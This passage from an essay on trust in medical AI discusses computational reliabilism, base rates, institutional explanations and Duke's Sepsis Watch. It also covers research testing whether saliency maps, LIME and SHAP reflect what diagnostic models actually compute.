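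Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, first applied the idea to computer simulations, which run through too many steps for anyone to follow. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world. For the X-ray software, validation could mean comparing scores with biopsies.
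- Robustness analysis asks whether models with different structures reach the same result. If they do, the result is less likely to be a quirk of one design.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgment of the people who build and assess the system. Durán and Formanek consider it weak evidence by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

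Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that staff may believe a dose is correct because a reliable system produced it. They also argue against relying on explanations instead. If a second program draws a heat map to show what the first one did, a radiologist has no more insight into the second program than into the first, so she can't tell whether the heat map is accurate. The problem has only moved from one opaque program to another, which Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, call the algorithm regress.

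The regress argument doesn't affect a readable model such as CURB-65, which needs no second program. It is also less damaging to heat maps than it looks, because reliabilism has a regress too. Durán and Formanek require that the methods used to certify a simulation also be reliable, and admit they cannot say where this chain ends. In practice, people stop when a method has passed enough tests. Defenders of heat maps can do the same if tests show that the maps match what the models compute.

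Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma seem to contradict themselves. For most of their paper, Durán and Jongsma present reliability as enough for justified belief, without transparency, but in one passage they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In a later reply, they again present computational reliabilism as an alternative that does not require anyone to look inside the algorithm, which suggests that they think reliability is enough without transparency.

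Durán and Jongsma are more cautious about acting on an algorithm's result than about believing it. In one of their examples, a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. For the sake of safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the algorithm's result and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma therefore regard reliability as necessary but not sufficient for a justified medical decision, so they fit the "accuracy is enough" camp less well than their title suggests.

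Véliz and colleagues doubt that belief and action separate so neatly. A diagnostic system may rest on assumptions about what counts as a normal body, and a treatment recommendation may rest on assumptions about pain or the value of a longer life. Neither doctor nor patient can find these assumptions in a black box. Durán and Jongsma blame the threat to autonomy on a lack of choice rather than on opacity, and would have the system list several treatments with their risks. But somebody still has to decide how to rank the list. A patient like Alice, who wants six more months, needs to know whether the ranking favours comfort over survival. The developers could tell her that without explaining any particular output.

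### Why Durán no longer stops at accuracy

In the more recent *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) treats accuracy as only one part of reliability. He discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It reached an AUC of 0.954. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original network had found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone could justifiably believe a man was a criminal because the network classified him as one. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection with what is known about either.

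Durán therefore sorts the evidence for reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, data handling and testing. The second is whether the system properly uses scientific concepts and expert knowledge, which is where the face classifier fails. The third is social, and includes replication and debate among the communities that accept or reject a system's results. In his view, reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, not just a past record, and it may be local. He thinks this is why IBM's Watson for Oncology, a cancer-treatment adviser developed in the United States, often disagreed with doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

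*Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026), the published version of the same chapter, extends the definition from a reliable algorithm to a reliable "algorithmic system", which includes the algorithm's social and technical surroundings. These additions make the theory more plausible but harder to use. Durán does not rank the indicators or say how to weigh them, so a hospital cannot use the theory to decide whether software with excellent test results but poor expert reviews is reliable.

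In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises three problems: whether the indicators can pass their warrant on to the results, whether anyone can judge an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features, and a kind of opacity that concerns errors. Durán's own comparison with a microscope illustrates the second problem. He says scientists trust microscopes partly because they build and calibrate them using the laws of optics. This is knowledge of the instrument's internal workings, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a deep neural network.

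### The opacity of doctors

Reliabilists also accuse their opponents of a double standard. London says that when a doctor judges how a patient's age and other illnesses will affect a treatment, she relies on associations in her brain that nobody else can inspect. She can give reasons afterwards, but many different reasons would fit the same decision, and the ones she gives may not be why she made it. Zerilli and colleagues, whose argument Durán and Jongsma adopt, reject the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision makers, and deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how they work.

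London has evidence that unaided judgment deserves less deference than it gets. For decades, psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes argued that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks, and professionals still tend to overrate themselves. These findings are a reason to replace some unaided judgments with a tested formula, but since the algorithms were simple, a formula that clinicians can read would be enough.

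Some differences between doctors and software could justify different standards. Colleagues and courts can question a doctor, as the defenders of explanation point out. Her mistakes also affect fewer patients. A radiologist who tends to overlook tumours behind the heart will miss them only in her own patients, and a second reader may catch some of them, whereas software with the same weakness will miss them in every hospital that uses it. But a hospital can run software on 10,000 old films and count the errors. It could hardly ask a radiologist to read that many, so in this respect software is easier to hold to account.

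The double-standard argument shows that opacity alone can't disqualify a source of medical advice, since it would disqualify doctors too. But it gives no reason to refuse an explanation when a good one is available and doesn't reduce accuracy.

### From many patients to one

Test results describe how software performs across a group of patients, but the radiologist is assessing only one. Suppose again that her software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and that two clinics each use it on 1,000 people.

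| | Screening programme | Specialist chest clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of lung cancer | 1% | 30% |
| People with cancer | 10 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 270 |
| People without cancer | 990 | 700 |
| False flags | 99 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9 of 108, about 8% | 270 of 340, about 79% |

The software is identical in both places. A flag is nine times as common among people with cancer (90%) as among people without it (10%), so it multiplies the odds of cancer by nine. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99 in the screening programme, and from 3:7 to 27:7 in the chest clinic.

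A reliabilist can accept all of this, since the radiologist can start from the risk for patients like hers and update it. It is harder to decide which patients are like hers. Suppose the software still catches 90% of cancers when a rib crosses a blood vessel at the suspicious spot, but wrongly flags 40% of healthy films with such a crossing. A flag then multiplies the odds of cancer by only 2.25, so a man who began with a 30% risk now has a risk of about 49%, rather than 79%. Yet 79% is still correct for the larger group of flagged patients who began with his risk, and he belongs to that group as well as to the smaller group with such a crossing. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference class problem.

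The narrower group seems the better guide, but narrow groups contain few patients. If only 12 films in the test set resembled this one and the software was right about 11 of them, its true success rate on such films could plausibly be from about 62% to nearly 100%. Nobody can publish a useful figure for every combination of age, symptom, machine and anatomy.

A faithful explanation could help here. If it showed that the score depended on the crossing, the radiologist could discount the score on anatomical grounds, without needing results from 500 similar films. But if the software had responded to an unfamiliar feature, such as a faint texture that no doctor recognises, the explanation would help her only if someone had checked how often that feature meant cancer.

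Reliabilists have three ways to narrow the gap without explanations. One is calibration, which gives the radiologist a probability instead of a bare flag. But the probabilities are only right in places like the one where the developers calibrated the scores. Scores that are right for the chest clinic would be far too high for the screening programme. Calibration also guarantees very little about individuals. In the chest clinic, software that gave every patient a score of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which patients were ill.

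Subgroup results are a better way to address the rib crossing, provided that someone suspected crossings were a problem and had enough films to check. Good overall calibration can hide differences between subgroups. For example, half the patients who score 0.8 might have had their films taken on portable machines. If 70% of those patients have cancer and 90% of the others do, the average is still 80%, which matches the score.

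The software could also decline to answer when it is uncertain. Shryock (2026), in *AI's new prescription*, reports on a framework from MIT researchers that flags when a clinical model's certainty exceeds the supporting evidence and suggests a particular test or a specialist's opinion. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says*, treat a similar quality, epistemic humility, as a condition for collaboration between people and AI. Abstaining should make the remaining answers more accurate, although it may leave the radiologist without help on the films she also finds hardest. Abstaining fails when the software is confidently wrong, as it could be if it had learned to associate a particular machine with cancer. Durán and Jongsma accept measures of uncertainty as one more indicator of reliability, but agree that these measures can't establish trust by themselves.

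Some decisions require more than a probability, even a perfect one. Holm borrows a case from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her doctor can tell her about the side effects and the system's accuracy, but not why this operation is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Holm concludes that validation may justify the doctor's belief that the system is right but still leave the doctor unable to deliberate properly with the patient. But as in Hal's case, explaining the software's computation might not give the patient the medical reason she lacks.

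Holm allows that validated accuracy may be enough for some other decisions. Sending the man with the cough for a CT scan is probably one of them. The scan is worth doing whether his risk is 49% or 79%, and it will give the radiologist new evidence that doesn't depend on the software. She would need a better reason to send him straight to a lung biopsy.

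## The case for an institutional explanation

The radiologist depends on people she has probably never met for both the heat map and the test record. They chose the films, decided which patients counted as having cancer and ran the tests. If they did this carelessly, the colours and the 90% mean very little. Theunissen and Browning start from this dependence. They regard reliability testing of the kind Durán and his co-authors propose as essential, but think it concentrates on the laboratory and neglects how clinicians will use the software.

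Theunissen and Browning borrow a comparison from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. A patient who signs a consent form before delicate surgery has read about the risks and precautions, but she lets the surgeon operate because she trusts the years of training, the board certification, the oversight by other surgeons and the professional codes, and believes that the medical system as a whole works to protect her health. Without that trust, a better form wouldn't help. Theunissen and Browning think a heat map or an accuracy score likewise helps only clinicians who already have grounds to trust the people who designed and deployed the AI system.

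The comparison suits heat maps better than accuracy scores. If the hospital tested the software on its own old films, the radiologist could have grounds for relying on it even if she thought poorly of the vendor. She would still have to trust the hospital's testers. So the argument shows that some institution must be trustworthy, though not necessarily the vendor.

Consent forms have a purpose besides supporting trust. *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI* (Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2024) draws on the history of informed consent to argue that offering people an explanation recognises their dignity. A patient may want one for that reason even if it doesn't change whom she trusts.

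### What clinicians need to know

An institutional explanation partly concerns how a system was designed and what it is intended to do. Theunissen and Browning discuss software that looks for melanoma in photographs of skin. A dermatologist knows that doctors detect melanoma mainly by its appearance. She also knows that the developers trained the software on such photographs, most of which showed light-skinned people. She therefore knows why the method could work and for which patients she should doubt it, without an explanation of any single result. She would defend her own reliability similarly, by describing her training and the cases she knows best.

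She also needs to know what the accuracy figure means where she works. Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit, centred images. Real clinics often produced blurred or dark images, which the software read badly or not at all, and it became a burden to the nurses. Clinicians can also misunderstand what a score predicts, as Theunissen and Browning think happened with the pneumonia model. They want engineers and clinicians to work together on site, because neither group knows enough to find such problems alone.

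Even a good explanation for relying on a model can go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals used a model from the health-records company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning find this defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease. Eight months later, the virus had mutated, a wider range of people were catching it and doctors had better studies, but the model was the same, so the original reasons for relying on it no longer held. An institutional explanation should therefore include guidelines for when the hospital will audit the system again and perhaps replace it.

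A change in the software or the disease can't be the only trigger for an audit. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate the oxygen in the blood, were tested in a mostly white population. A 2020 study found that they often overestimated oxygen in people with darker skin, who could be sicker than their readings suggested. The devices had made this error all along, and only a comparison between groups of patients could reveal it.

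The last part concerns values. At its present threshold, the X-ray software catches 18 of 20 cancers and raises 98 false alarms. A lower threshold might catch 19 and raise 196. The hospital would find one more cancer and send 98 more healthy people for scans, and statistics can't determine whether that is worth it. Theunissen and Browning argue that doctors shouldn't make such choices alone, because that risks paternalism and overtreatment. They want clinicians to know which values the designers built into the system so they can discuss them with patients.

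They illustrate the danger with a story about one author's friend. After gruelling chemotherapy got rid of her cancer, doctors told her that a machine-learning system predicted another round would make a recurrence much less likely. They couldn't tell her how the developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, what factors it had used or when anyone had last evaluated it. She found them very pushy, because they treated the prediction as reason enough for another round, while she was weighing how miserable the treatment had been.

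The story is second-hand and gives only the patient's side. Still, the hospital could have prepared three of the four missing answers in advance for every patient. The fourth question, which factors the system used in her case, calls for a per-decision explanation, and an institutional explanation could answer it only in general terms. Even with all four answers, she would not have known whether the extra protection was worth another round of chemotherapy, though her doctors might have been less insistent.

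### An explanation for the X-ray software

An institutional explanation of the X-ray software could fit on a page. The entries below are invented.

| Item | What the radiologist would read | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A second opinion on adult chest X-rays. A radiologist reads every film. | Yes, from the vendor's documents and the hospital's records |
| Training data | 100,000 films from four hospitals, few of them from portable machines | Only with access to the vendor's files |
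| Meaning of "cancer" | A biopsy confirmed lung cancer within a year of the film | Partly, by rechecking a sample of patients |
| Performance here | On 5,000 of this hospital's own films, 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. About one flag in six is right. | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Known weaknesses | Many false alarms where a rib crosses a blood vessel. No test on patients who have had part of a lung removed. | Each listed weakness, yes. Nobody can confirm that the list is complete. |
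| Threshold | Radiologists and patients chose it together. They accepted about 98 false alarms per 1,000 patients to catch nine cancers in ten. | The numbers, yes. The choice is open to argument. |
| Next audit | In six months, or sooner if the hospital changes its X-ray machines or the share of flagged films rises by a quarter | Yes, if the hospital publishes the dates and results |
| Who answers for it | A named radiologist takes questions. A committee can switch the software off. | The names, yes. Whether the committee would act is harder to know. |

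The list of weaknesses would help the radiologist with the man who has a cough, because it includes rib crossings like the one on his film. The local test is also useful, but less precise than it looks. If 2% of the 5,000 patients had lung cancer, the sensitivity figure is based on 100 cancers, and the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had put much of this into practice before Theunissen and Browning published their argument. About one in five patients admitted there develops sepsis, and about one in ten of those dies in hospital. In November 2018 the hospital launched Sepsis Watch. Every hour, its deep neural network estimates which adults in the emergency department are likely to meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. A nurse watches the scores on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor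 about each high-risk patient, and the doctor decides whether to treat.

In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built the system and why they did not try to explain its scores. Doctors do not agree on a single definition of sepsis, and experts often disagree about individual patients. The recommended treatment is also largely the same whatever the cause, so knowing the reasons behind a score would rarely change the treatment.

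The team tried to earn trust in other ways. They trained the model on Duke's own records, compared it with other methods and showed staff individual cases, including failures. They ran it silently for three months before launch. They also registered a trial in advance, appointed a board to monitor safety and talked openly about switching the system off if care did not improve.

Staff received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, which the team based partly on drug labels. It listed an AUC of 0.88 on patients held back from training and 0.94 on patients from a later six-month period. It warned against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation and instructed staff to stop using it if its performance declined. It also stated that the model gives no rationale for a high score.

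The tablet showed patients in red if they scored above 60%, but only 20% of these alerts were correct. A nurse who read the score as a probability would have badly overestimated the danger. The team could tolerate so many false alerts because each one led to a phone call rather than to treatment.

The nurses soon began reading each patient's chart before phoning, which the designers had not planned, so that they could present the whole case and answer the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs need no explanation but that clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. At Duke, a nurse rather than the software supplied the reasons for each patient.

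Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors who took their calls. The nurses praised the system's accuracy, but the doctors trusted it less. One doctor had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them. Both groups felt they knew too little about machine learning, so they judged the model by their own experience. Several doctors asked to hear about cases they had missed but the model had caught.

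Another doctor had noticed that whenever he ordered a blood culture, the phone rang an hour later. He reasonably suspected that the model was reacting to his order. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, report that they deliberately included clinicians' actions among the inputs because this improved performance. But an alert may therefore partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion of infection. He could have learned this from an institutional explanation, without an explanation of any particular score.

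It is less clear whether patients did better. Sendak and colleagues report that the system ran 99.34% of the time during its six-month pilot, but they give treatment and mortality figures only from before the launch. In that period, 51% of sepsis patients received antibiotics and two recommended blood tests within three hours, and 8.9% died in hospital. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a review article, nevertheless cites some of these pre-launch figures as evidence of improvement.

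*Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, BiotechHunter's copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 32,003 participants and a completion date of July 2019. MedPath's copy describes a single-group trial whose main outcome was completion of recommended treatment. With this design, the researchers could compare patients only with earlier patients, so they could not easily separate the software's effect from that of a nurse who phoned doctors and checked that treatment happened. Duke's clinicians believed that most failures in sepsis care came from poor follow-up rather than missed diagnoses, so the nurse may have mattered more than the software.

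Better results are possible with a similar tool. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, also a before-and-after comparison, reports that after two other emergency departments introduced a sepsis model, completion of the recommended treatment rose by 5.0 percentage points and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points.

### Why believe the institution?

The obvious objection to an institutional explanation is that it comes from the institution that wants clinicians to rely on the software. Most of what is known about Sepsis Watch comes from people who built it or worked with them. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation claims that Duke has doubled its completion of the three-hour treatment bundle since the launch. The starting figure can't be the published baseline of 51%, because doubling that would give more than 100%. The claim is about the figures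 Duke reports to the federal government, which may be based on a different measure or sample. A clinician who read only the claim could not tell how large the improvement was.

Duke's openness also had limits. Sendak and colleagues write that the team called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used "artificial intelligence" in any communication or presentation. This may have prevented needless alarm, but an institution that chooses its words to avoid resistance is trying to influence its staff as well as inform them. The safety board also included the chief nursing officer, although the team describes the board as external.

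An institutional explanation is therefore most useful when it contains claims that other people can test and commitments that would constrain the institution. Staff can enforce a published audit date and a threshold for switching the software off, but not a promise to audit it "regularly". *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) treats explainability as one of several accountability tools. It cites European guidelines that call for audits by internal or external auditors and for redress when a system does harm. Duke estimated that Sepsis Watch needed about 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding the work of students and trainees, and many hospitals could not spare that much for each product they use.

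In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) ask when an institution does not deserve trust. They adapt the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account, on which trusting someone means relying on her to do something and believing that she has a commitment to do it. They add two conditions for institutions. One is that people have to rely on an institution they distrust, as Black patients in the United States may have to rely on a health system that has treated them worse than other patients. The other is that people have good reason to think the institution lacks a commitment it ought to have, such as caring for them properly.

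The second condition matters more. A patient who depends on an excellent hospital could distrust it because of a false rumour, but this would not make the hospital untrustworthy. The first condition, though, explains why bad institutions can last. Patients with nowhere else to go will keep coming, so a hospital can't treat their attendance as a sign of trust.

De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, a system that estimates a patient's risk of misusing opioids. They argue that clinicians often believe its score over the patient's account of her pain. She has no effective way to clear her record or learn which factors raised her score. This example also shows a weakness in relying on institutional explanations alone. If NarxCare had counted somebody else's prescription as hers, she would need to see what had raised her score to find the mistake, because even an excellent account of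 the system's design and audits would not reveal it.

The same difficulty arises with unusual patients. Suppose a surgeon removed part of a man's lung ten years ago, and the software flags his film. The radiologist can learn from the institutional explanation that nobody tested the software on such patients, so she knows not to give the flag much weight. But she can't learn from it whether the software has found a tumour or reacted to the old surgery. And if the developers never thought of cases like his, the explanation won't include a warning at all.

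### Justification instead of explanation

The radiologist wants to know whether she should rely on the software, but a patient may want to know whether the resulting decision is right. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, put the patient's question first. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John donates blood because he suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and knows the service will test the blood. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

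Babic and colleagues compare the review of an algorithm with an appeal in an American court. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police. She still reviews whether the reasons in his written decision are sound, and does not try to discover what moved him. Babic and colleagues think post hoc explanations are meant to give motivating reasons but fail to do so. In their view, people need a good normative reason for an algorithmic decision.

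They imagine that software has put a patient called Tom low in the queue for a kidney. He could not tell from a list of the inputs that influenced his position whether it was fair. A justification might compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of good health with those of other patients. It might also rule out some considerations, such as race, whatever the consequences.

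In an extreme version, the queue contains 50 Black patients in their twenties in good health and 50 white patients in their fifties in poor health. The software puts the white patients in the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. A fair lottery could in principle have produced the same order, but they think a lottery would normally be the wrong way to allocate organs.

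They conclude that institutions owe the people affected a justification rather than an explanation. The duty seems strongest to them when a sensitive decision involves something scarce, such as medical care. In less serious cases, people might have to apply for a justification, as they would for an appeal. They also want humans to do the moral reasoning, whereas in Justifiable AI, which Savulescu also helped to devise, a program drafts the justifications.

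Like Theunissen and Browning, Babic and colleagues think trust in medicine depends heavily on institutions. People trust an approved drug partly because they believe the regulator wants to protect them. But Theunissen and Browning mainly want to tell clinicians why a system is reliable in their setting, whereas Babic and colleagues want to tell the people affected why its benefits and harms are fairly distributed. A hospital could use a thoroughly audited system that predicts transplant survival very well to run an unjust waiting list. The two accounts are most similar on thresholds, where Theunissen and Browning also ask designers to defend a choice of values.

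Justifications are not as independent of explanations as Babic and colleagues suggest. If race must never enter the decision, somebody has to check whether it did. Leaving race out of the inputs is not enough, because a postcode can stand in for it. The hospital could give Tom respectable reasons about age and health even if his postcode had determined the decision. Babic and colleagues reply that requiring a justification at least exposes the stated reasons to scrutiny, and that people should also examine the pattern of outcomes. Examining outcomes could reveal the problem, but only to someone with data on the whole queue, which Tom does not have.

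The comparison with appeals also works less well for diagnosis. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them, while the radiologist disputes a fact. There are good reasons to investigate the man with the cough further if he has a tumour, but most of them disappear if his film shows only a rib crossing a vessel. Babic and colleagues require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, so in her patient's case they still depend on the test record.

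## Whether an explanation shows what the model did

A heat map helps the radiologist discount a score only if it matches what the software computed. If the colour sits on the rib crossing but the software responded to something else, she will dismiss the warning for a bad reason. Researchers have tested the most common explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Knowing roughly what each method calculates makes the results easier to interpret.

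### LIME and SHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the black box with a simple formula for one patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's record, for example by changing the temperature or deleting a blood result, and runs the black box on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the real record. The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model.

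Babic and colleagues object that such a formula holds only for one patient and others very similar to them. They compare it to a straight line that touches a curve and follows it closely only near the point of contact. The formula for another patient may have quite different weights, even though the model is the same.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff among players. The players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and a baseline prediction. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. Because an input's effect can depend on which inputs came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. The credit for input $i$ is

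$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that came before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction from that group alone. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose two models predict the risk of sepsis from fever and high levels of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients.

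| Patient | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 10% | 10% |
| Fever alone | 20% | 30% |
| High lactate alone | 30% | 40% |
| Both signs | 60% | 60% |

In Model A, fever adds 10 points if it is counted first and 30 if it is counted after lactate, so its Shapley value for a patient with both signs is the average, 20 points. Lactate adds 20 or 40 points, so its value is 30. The two values add up to 50 points, the gap between 10% and 60%, but they don't show that fever adds three times as much when lactate is high. In Model B, fever always adds 20 points and lactate always adds 30, so its Shapley values are the same as Model A's.

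A doctor who sees "fever +20, lactate +30" can't tell which model she is using. She would probably expect the patient's risk to fall by 30 points, to 30%, if his lactate returned to normal. Model B would give 30%, but Model A would give 20%. The Shapley values divide the credit correctly according to their own rule, but they don't show how much the predicted risk would change with his lactate.

LIME's answer for Model A depends on how heavily it counts each patient in the table. If it counts all four equally, its weights are also 20 and 30. If it almost excludes the patient with neither sign, because he least resembles the patient with both, the weights become 30 and 40. The resulting formula fits the other three patients exactly but predicts a risk of minus 10% for him. So two standard methods can give different weights for a model with two inputs, without any arithmetical mistake.

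Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so SHAP usually has to approximate the credit it gives each input. SHAP also needs predictions from incomplete records, which most models can't make. Programs typically fill the gaps with values from other patients, so the credits depend partly on which patients the programmer chose.

### How a heat map gets its colours

The simplest saliency map shows how quickly the score would change as each pixel became brighter, a rate called the gradient. For a model with the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is the two weights, and it describes the model very well. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the network already gives a film a very high cancer score, brightening one pixel may barely change that score, so a pixel in the middle of the tumour can look unimportant.

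Other methods try to fix this. Integrated gradients starts from a blank image, fades in the real one and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the layers and discards negative influences. Grad-CAM uses the last layer that detects patterns in the image, so it colours a broad patch rather than single pixels. The vendor's choice of method affects what the radiologist sees.

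### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that don't require knowing what the correct saliency map looks like. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each step. Randomising the weights erases everything the network learned, so a map that still looks the same afterwards can't show what the trained network learned.

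Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values were scrambled almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and a viewer could easily have accepted it as an explanation.

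In the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit had determined the output. They noticed that the maps which failed looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning.

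This should worry the radiologist, because a rib crossing a blood vessel has many edges, and a method that mostly traces edges would colour the crossing whether or not the software had used it.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a random network. It may therefore have failed in 2018 partly because the pictures contained only one thing to outline. Passing these tests is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

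### Tests on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency map methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. They first measured how well each map matched the area that experts had marked as diseased. The score runs from 0 to 1, rising when a map colours diseased pixels and falling when it colours healthy ones.

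| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average area for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row contains the most damaging result. Arun and colleagues averaged the diseased areas of earlier patients and used the result as the map for everyone, regardless of what each patient's film showed. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, did significantly better than this average map.

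No method passed every test. XRAI failed the randomised-weights test on both sets of films. Guided backpropagation passed it on both, which fits the criticism that the result depends on the task. The comparison isn't exact, because Arun and colleagues also used a different pass mark, requiring the map to change at least as much as it would for a different patient's film.

They also trained the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compared the maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the collapsed-lung maps scored between 0.176 and 0.643, compared with 0.976 for networks trained to outline the disease. Low repeatability doesn't prove the maps are unfaithful, since two networks could make the same diagnosis from different features. But after a software update, the radiologist could see the same score for the same film but the colour in a different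 place.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of abnormality, and a separate group of radiologists then outlined the same X-rays as a human benchmark. Of the seven saliency methods, Grad-CAM was generally the best. According to the preprint, its outlines still agreed 26.6% less with the first pair's than the benchmark group's did, averaged over the ten abnormalities. For two of the ten, Grad-CAM agreed with the first pair more closely than the benchmark group did.

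Grad-CAM fell furthest below the benchmark on lung lesions, the category closest to the radiologist's case, where its overlap was 76.2% worse. It generally did worse on abnormalities that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. The maps could be poor even when the underlying network was accurate. The network detected tubes and other devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point on the map lay on the device only 36% of the time. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the researchers concluded such maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

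These comparisons measure whether a map marks the disease, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. If a network identifies collapsed lungs by the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful map would colour the drain and score poorly for location. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a bad map. Either way, a user who expects the colour to mark the disease will be misled.

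Newer work has not settled whether these maps show what the model did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the randomised-weights test on its own image classification method and reported that the maps changed greatly, as they should. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a chest X-ray model that produces a map as part of its calculation. It compares these maps and Grad-CAM's with radiologists' outlines, so the comparison again measures location. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a tuberculosis study, shows Grad-CAM and XRAI maps side by side. The two usually highlight similar regions but occasionally differ in how much they highlight and how strongly.

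Other researchers still ask clinicians whether the maps look sensible. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians rated 100 heat maps for plausibility and gave them an average of 4.39 out of 5, though they saw colour on visible artefacts in nine. All 100 came from films that the model had classified correctly, and Adebayo and colleagues found plausibility to be a poor guide. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* is more careful, warning that a map in an anatomically plausible place does not establish that the model relies on clinically meaningful features.

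### The COVID-19 shortcut

The best argument for these methods comes from people who used them to examine a model before any patient depended on it. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned.

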